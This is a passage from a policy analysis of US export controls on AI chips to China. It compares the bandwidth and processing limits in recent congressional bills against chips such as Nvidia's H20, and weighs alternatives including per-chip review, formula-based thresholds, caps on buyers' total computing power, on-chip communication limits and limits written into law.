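Several recent bills in Congress have longer lists of limits. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April, keeps 3A090's figures for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and adds three limits on how fast a chip moves data. A data-centre chip that reached any of them would need a licence for China. The Senate Banking Committee's text of Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act also set a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which would cover the H20, according to Transformer's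 *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reports that the SAFE Chips Act uses the same kind of test with higher figures.

| Property, in gigabytes per second | H20 | AI OVERWATCH limit | SAFE Chips limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | about 4,000 | 1,400 | 4,100 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| The two added together | about 4,900 | 1,700 | 5,000 |

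The H20 exceeds two of the AI OVERWATCH limits but falls just under all three in the SAFE Chips Act, which would hold sales to China at about the H20's level until 2028. But if the H20 has the same PCIe connection as the H100 and exporters had to count it, the chip's combined figure would be about 5,030, which is over the SAFE Chips Act's limit.

The lower limits would leave Nvidia with a much less useful chip to sell. With memory bandwidth just under 1,400 gigabytes per second, the chip would take about 50 milliseconds to read the weights in the earlier 70-gigabyte example, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for the H20. Nvidia could still add more memory, because neither bill limits memory capacity.

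A longer list also covers more products by accident. The chips in many data-centre network switches move far more than 1,100 gigabytes per second but do little arithmetic. The AI OVERWATCH Act exempts central processing units and chips not meant for data centres, but has no clear exemption for switches. The need for a licence might depend on whether a switch chip contains a "digital processing unit". BIS would probably have to issue a correction, as it did after writing broad definitions of its own.

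### A general standard, or a review of each new chip

Congress could also avoid relying entirely on numbers. Both of Banks's bills cover products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. That wording would clearly have covered the A800, which was an A100 with slower links. The H20 is a harder case because its status would depend on whether officials had in mind training models or using them to answer users, which a company could not determine from a datasheet.

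BIS could instead review every new data-centre chip before its maker first sold it to China. It would have few decisions to make, since Nvidia released only five chips for China in the first two rounds of limits. The 1998 defense act set up a similar system for computers. Exporters notified Commerce of a proposed sale and needed a licence if another department objected in writing within ten days.

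The default matters most in such a system. Officials left the H20 uncontrolled for 16 months after Raimondo's warning, so under the ten-day system they might well have let it through. If Nvidia had needed approval first, the same indecision would have kept the chip out of China. An approval requirement might also have kept out harmless chips and given officials little reason to hurry.

Companies would no longer have a number to check while designing a chip. BIS could reduce that problem by ruling on a proposed specification before the company ordered parts. Nvidia might then have avoided much of its $4.5 billion charge on the H20, if BIS had kept to its ruling.

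### Limits that move by formula or on a date

A limit written as a formula can change without a new rule, as the open-weight clause of January 2025 was meant to do for AI models. In 2000, GAO collected several such ideas for computers. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratory, Commerce would have checked every six months which American processors had entered mass production, then set the limit at a multiple of one processor's speed. Under another, exporters would have needed a licence for any computer fast enough to make a public list of the world's 500 most powerful.

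With these formulas, the government would not have had to keep raising the limit. But one government official objected that the limit would then be based on sales rather than national security. Other experts doubted that the sales figures would be reliable.

The same objection applies to AI chips. In 2023 the limit of 4,800 was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP. If BIS had tied the limit to 30 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the limit would have risen to about 10,900 with the B200. China would have received better chips each time American ones improved. Such a rule would suit a policy of keeping a fixed lead, but in 2022 the US government said it wanted as large a lead as possible.

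A formula also leaves the choice of property unchanged, so raising the arithmetic limit would not have stopped the A800 or the H20.

A fixed review date is more promising because officials can reconsider the measure as well as the number. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts recommended reviewing any measure used to control computers every two years. If BIS had followed that schedule from October 2022, its first two reviews would have fallen in October 2024 and October 2026. The A800 would have sold freely for longer, but BIS would have had to consider the H20 six months before it sent its letter. Reviews can add stability only if BIS makes few changes between them, and it would still need a way to deal with urgent cases.

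The AI OVERWATCH Act uses a date differently. BIS could eventually license older chips such as the H200 for China, but would have to refuse any data-centre chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026" with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The 2023 density tests would also apply to new chips. The higher ceiling of 21,000 applies to older chips, so a company could not design a new product to fit under it. This would be a strong defence against another H800, but not against another H20. A new chip with the H20's specifications would need a licence because of its memory, but would fall just outside the class that BIS must refuse.

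### Limits on totals or on use

Buyers can get around a limit on single machines by linking many weaker ones. In 2000 GAO reported that people had built clusters of ordinary computers with up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for one machine was 28,000. Linking them added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost. GAO called the control "ineffective" for this reason. Clusters were harder to run, however, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found them less capable than a single powerful computer.

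A limit on each buyer's total computing power gives chipmakers less reason to design chips just under a chip-level threshold. Suppose BIS had allowed each Chinese company 26.9 million TPP a year, the amount that small buyers elsewhere could have received under the AI Diffusion Rule. A company could have bought about 5,400 A800s or 11,400 H20s each year. Tencent's order of at least 100,000 H20s would have used up almost nine years' allowance, but DeepSeek could have bought its 2,048 H800s within two years.

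For this to work, BIS would have to count every data-centre chip, including those below the 3A090 limits, which the January 2025 national allocations left out. It would also need a separate total for memory bandwidth, because a total based on arithmetic understates what chips like the H20 can do.

Limits on total purchases are hard to enforce when buyers can set up new companies or use smugglers. Limits on use are even harder to enforce, since an inspector who finds a computer in the right building may not know what it is calculating. In early 2002, the Commerce Department had yet to complete more than 700 checks on computers in China, where the Chinese government decided when checks could take place.

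Inspections are more practical at an independent data centre in Malaysia, because its owner will need American chips in future. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on this in its November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese customers. Limits on single chips can't solve the problem of such rentals. But BIS will have to revise its figure of 12,000,000 TPP if developers learn to train strong models with less computing power.

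### Restrictions built into the chip

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a different approach. Makers could sell powerful chips that communicated at full speed in groups of up to 256, as long as communication outside the group was limited to 1 gigabyte per second. This would restrict large-scale training without slowing individual chips.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have formed eight such groups. Each chip's network card could send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers, but most of that capacity would have been unusable between groups. A single group would have needed about 15 months for the training run that took the full cluster 57 days.

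How much the limit slows training depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. A group training a model with 70 billion weights might have to send 140 gigabytes of adjustments to the other groups after each round. If each group has 256 H100s and processes four million tokens per round, the calculation takes about 15 seconds at the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved. Sending the adjustments would take at least another 140 seconds if the whole group shared 1 gigabyte per second. If each chip could send 1 gigabyte per second, it would take about half a second, and the limit would hardly matter.

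Developers could also have their chips exchange results less often. Researchers have trained models on separate groups of chips that exchange results only once every few hundred rounds. Even with one exchange every 100 rounds, the 140-second delay would add only about 9 per cent to the training time in this example, although the model might learn less from each round.

With this restriction, an A800 or H800 would have been much less useful in large clusters. The H20 would have been harder to use for training but almost as useful for answering users' queries, because eight of them can hold a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. Groups of H20s could also generate attempts at problems for reinforcement learning and send them out as text, which takes up little space.

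The restriction would have to cover every route data could take out of the chip, including the connection to the server's main processor, because otherwise the server could pass the data on. Owners could also try to disable the mechanism. In GAO's 2000 study, officials warned of the same problem with remote monitoring of computers, saying that a user with unsupervised access could tamper with the equipment unnoticed. They added that customers worried about privacy might buy elsewhere.

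Those concerns persist. An August 2025 amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a study of ways to prevent unauthorised chip use, including whether these methods would slow the chips or create new security weaknesses. The Chip Security Act, a simpler measure now before Congress, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That could help find smuggled chips, but it would not have stopped sales of the A800 or H20, which Nvidia sold openly.

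### Limits written into law

Congress has come close to setting the chip limits itself. A September 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made it US policy to deny licenses for chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or above. The industry association SIA (2025) objected that the bill had skipped the normal committee process and that companies could not meet its requirements in practice. The Senate passed the bill, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

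The AI OVERWATCH Act has got further. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment with the same numerical limits in June, and by July lawmakers were moving to add it to the defense bill with two other export control measures. China called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. Congress has not yet passed it.

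According to Faisal, the current version of the bill would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it would address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act shows how a law could slow revision. BIS could not change the technical limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for AI competition with China, and the bill set no deadline for the strategy. BIS would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and have to consult Congress at least 30 days before a change took effect. Two years is longer than BIS took to restrict either the A800 or the H20. If Congress had enacted the 2022 test with the same waiting period, Nvidia might have sold the A800 and H800 in China until at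 least late 2024.

But the text may give BIS a faster way to expand the limits. It covers any chip classified under 3A090 and doesn't tie that entry to its wording on a particular date. BIS could apparently add a new kind of chip to 3A090 by interim final rule, and the law would then cover it too. BIS could not remove the law's own limits as easily. The "functionally equivalent" clause might also let BIS act early, although companies would probably dispute how far it could go under either provision.

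A law of this kind would mostly slow the loosening of export limits. Before licensing H20s in the summer of 2025, BIS would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence, or 60 days for applications submitted between 10 July and 7 September, and certify that the sale would not harm national security. Chinese companies and Nvidia would have had less reason to expect a sudden reversal.

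Congress can change its mind too. The September 2025 bill set a policy of denial for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Eight months later, the AI OVERWATCH Act raised that figure to 21,000 for older chips because it writes the administration's January 2026 rule on the H200 into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

### Which changes could improve both speed and stability?

Statutory limits and fixed review dates make controls more stable but slower to change, especially if they also prevent BIS from tightening a control between reviews. The delay is less of a problem if BIS can tighten a control quickly but must give notice and a written justification before loosening one. The MTOPS reports are a reason to have someone outside the department check that justification.

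Limits joined by "or" could improve both, because BIS would have fewer overlooked properties to address later. They would work best alongside a review of each new chip before its first sale to China. BIS could catch a chip like the H20 before Chinese companies had bought 1.5 million of them, and Nvidia would know whether it could sell the chip before committing billions of dollars to parts. This would require officials to make a decision they avoided for 16 months and keep to it when trade talks begin.
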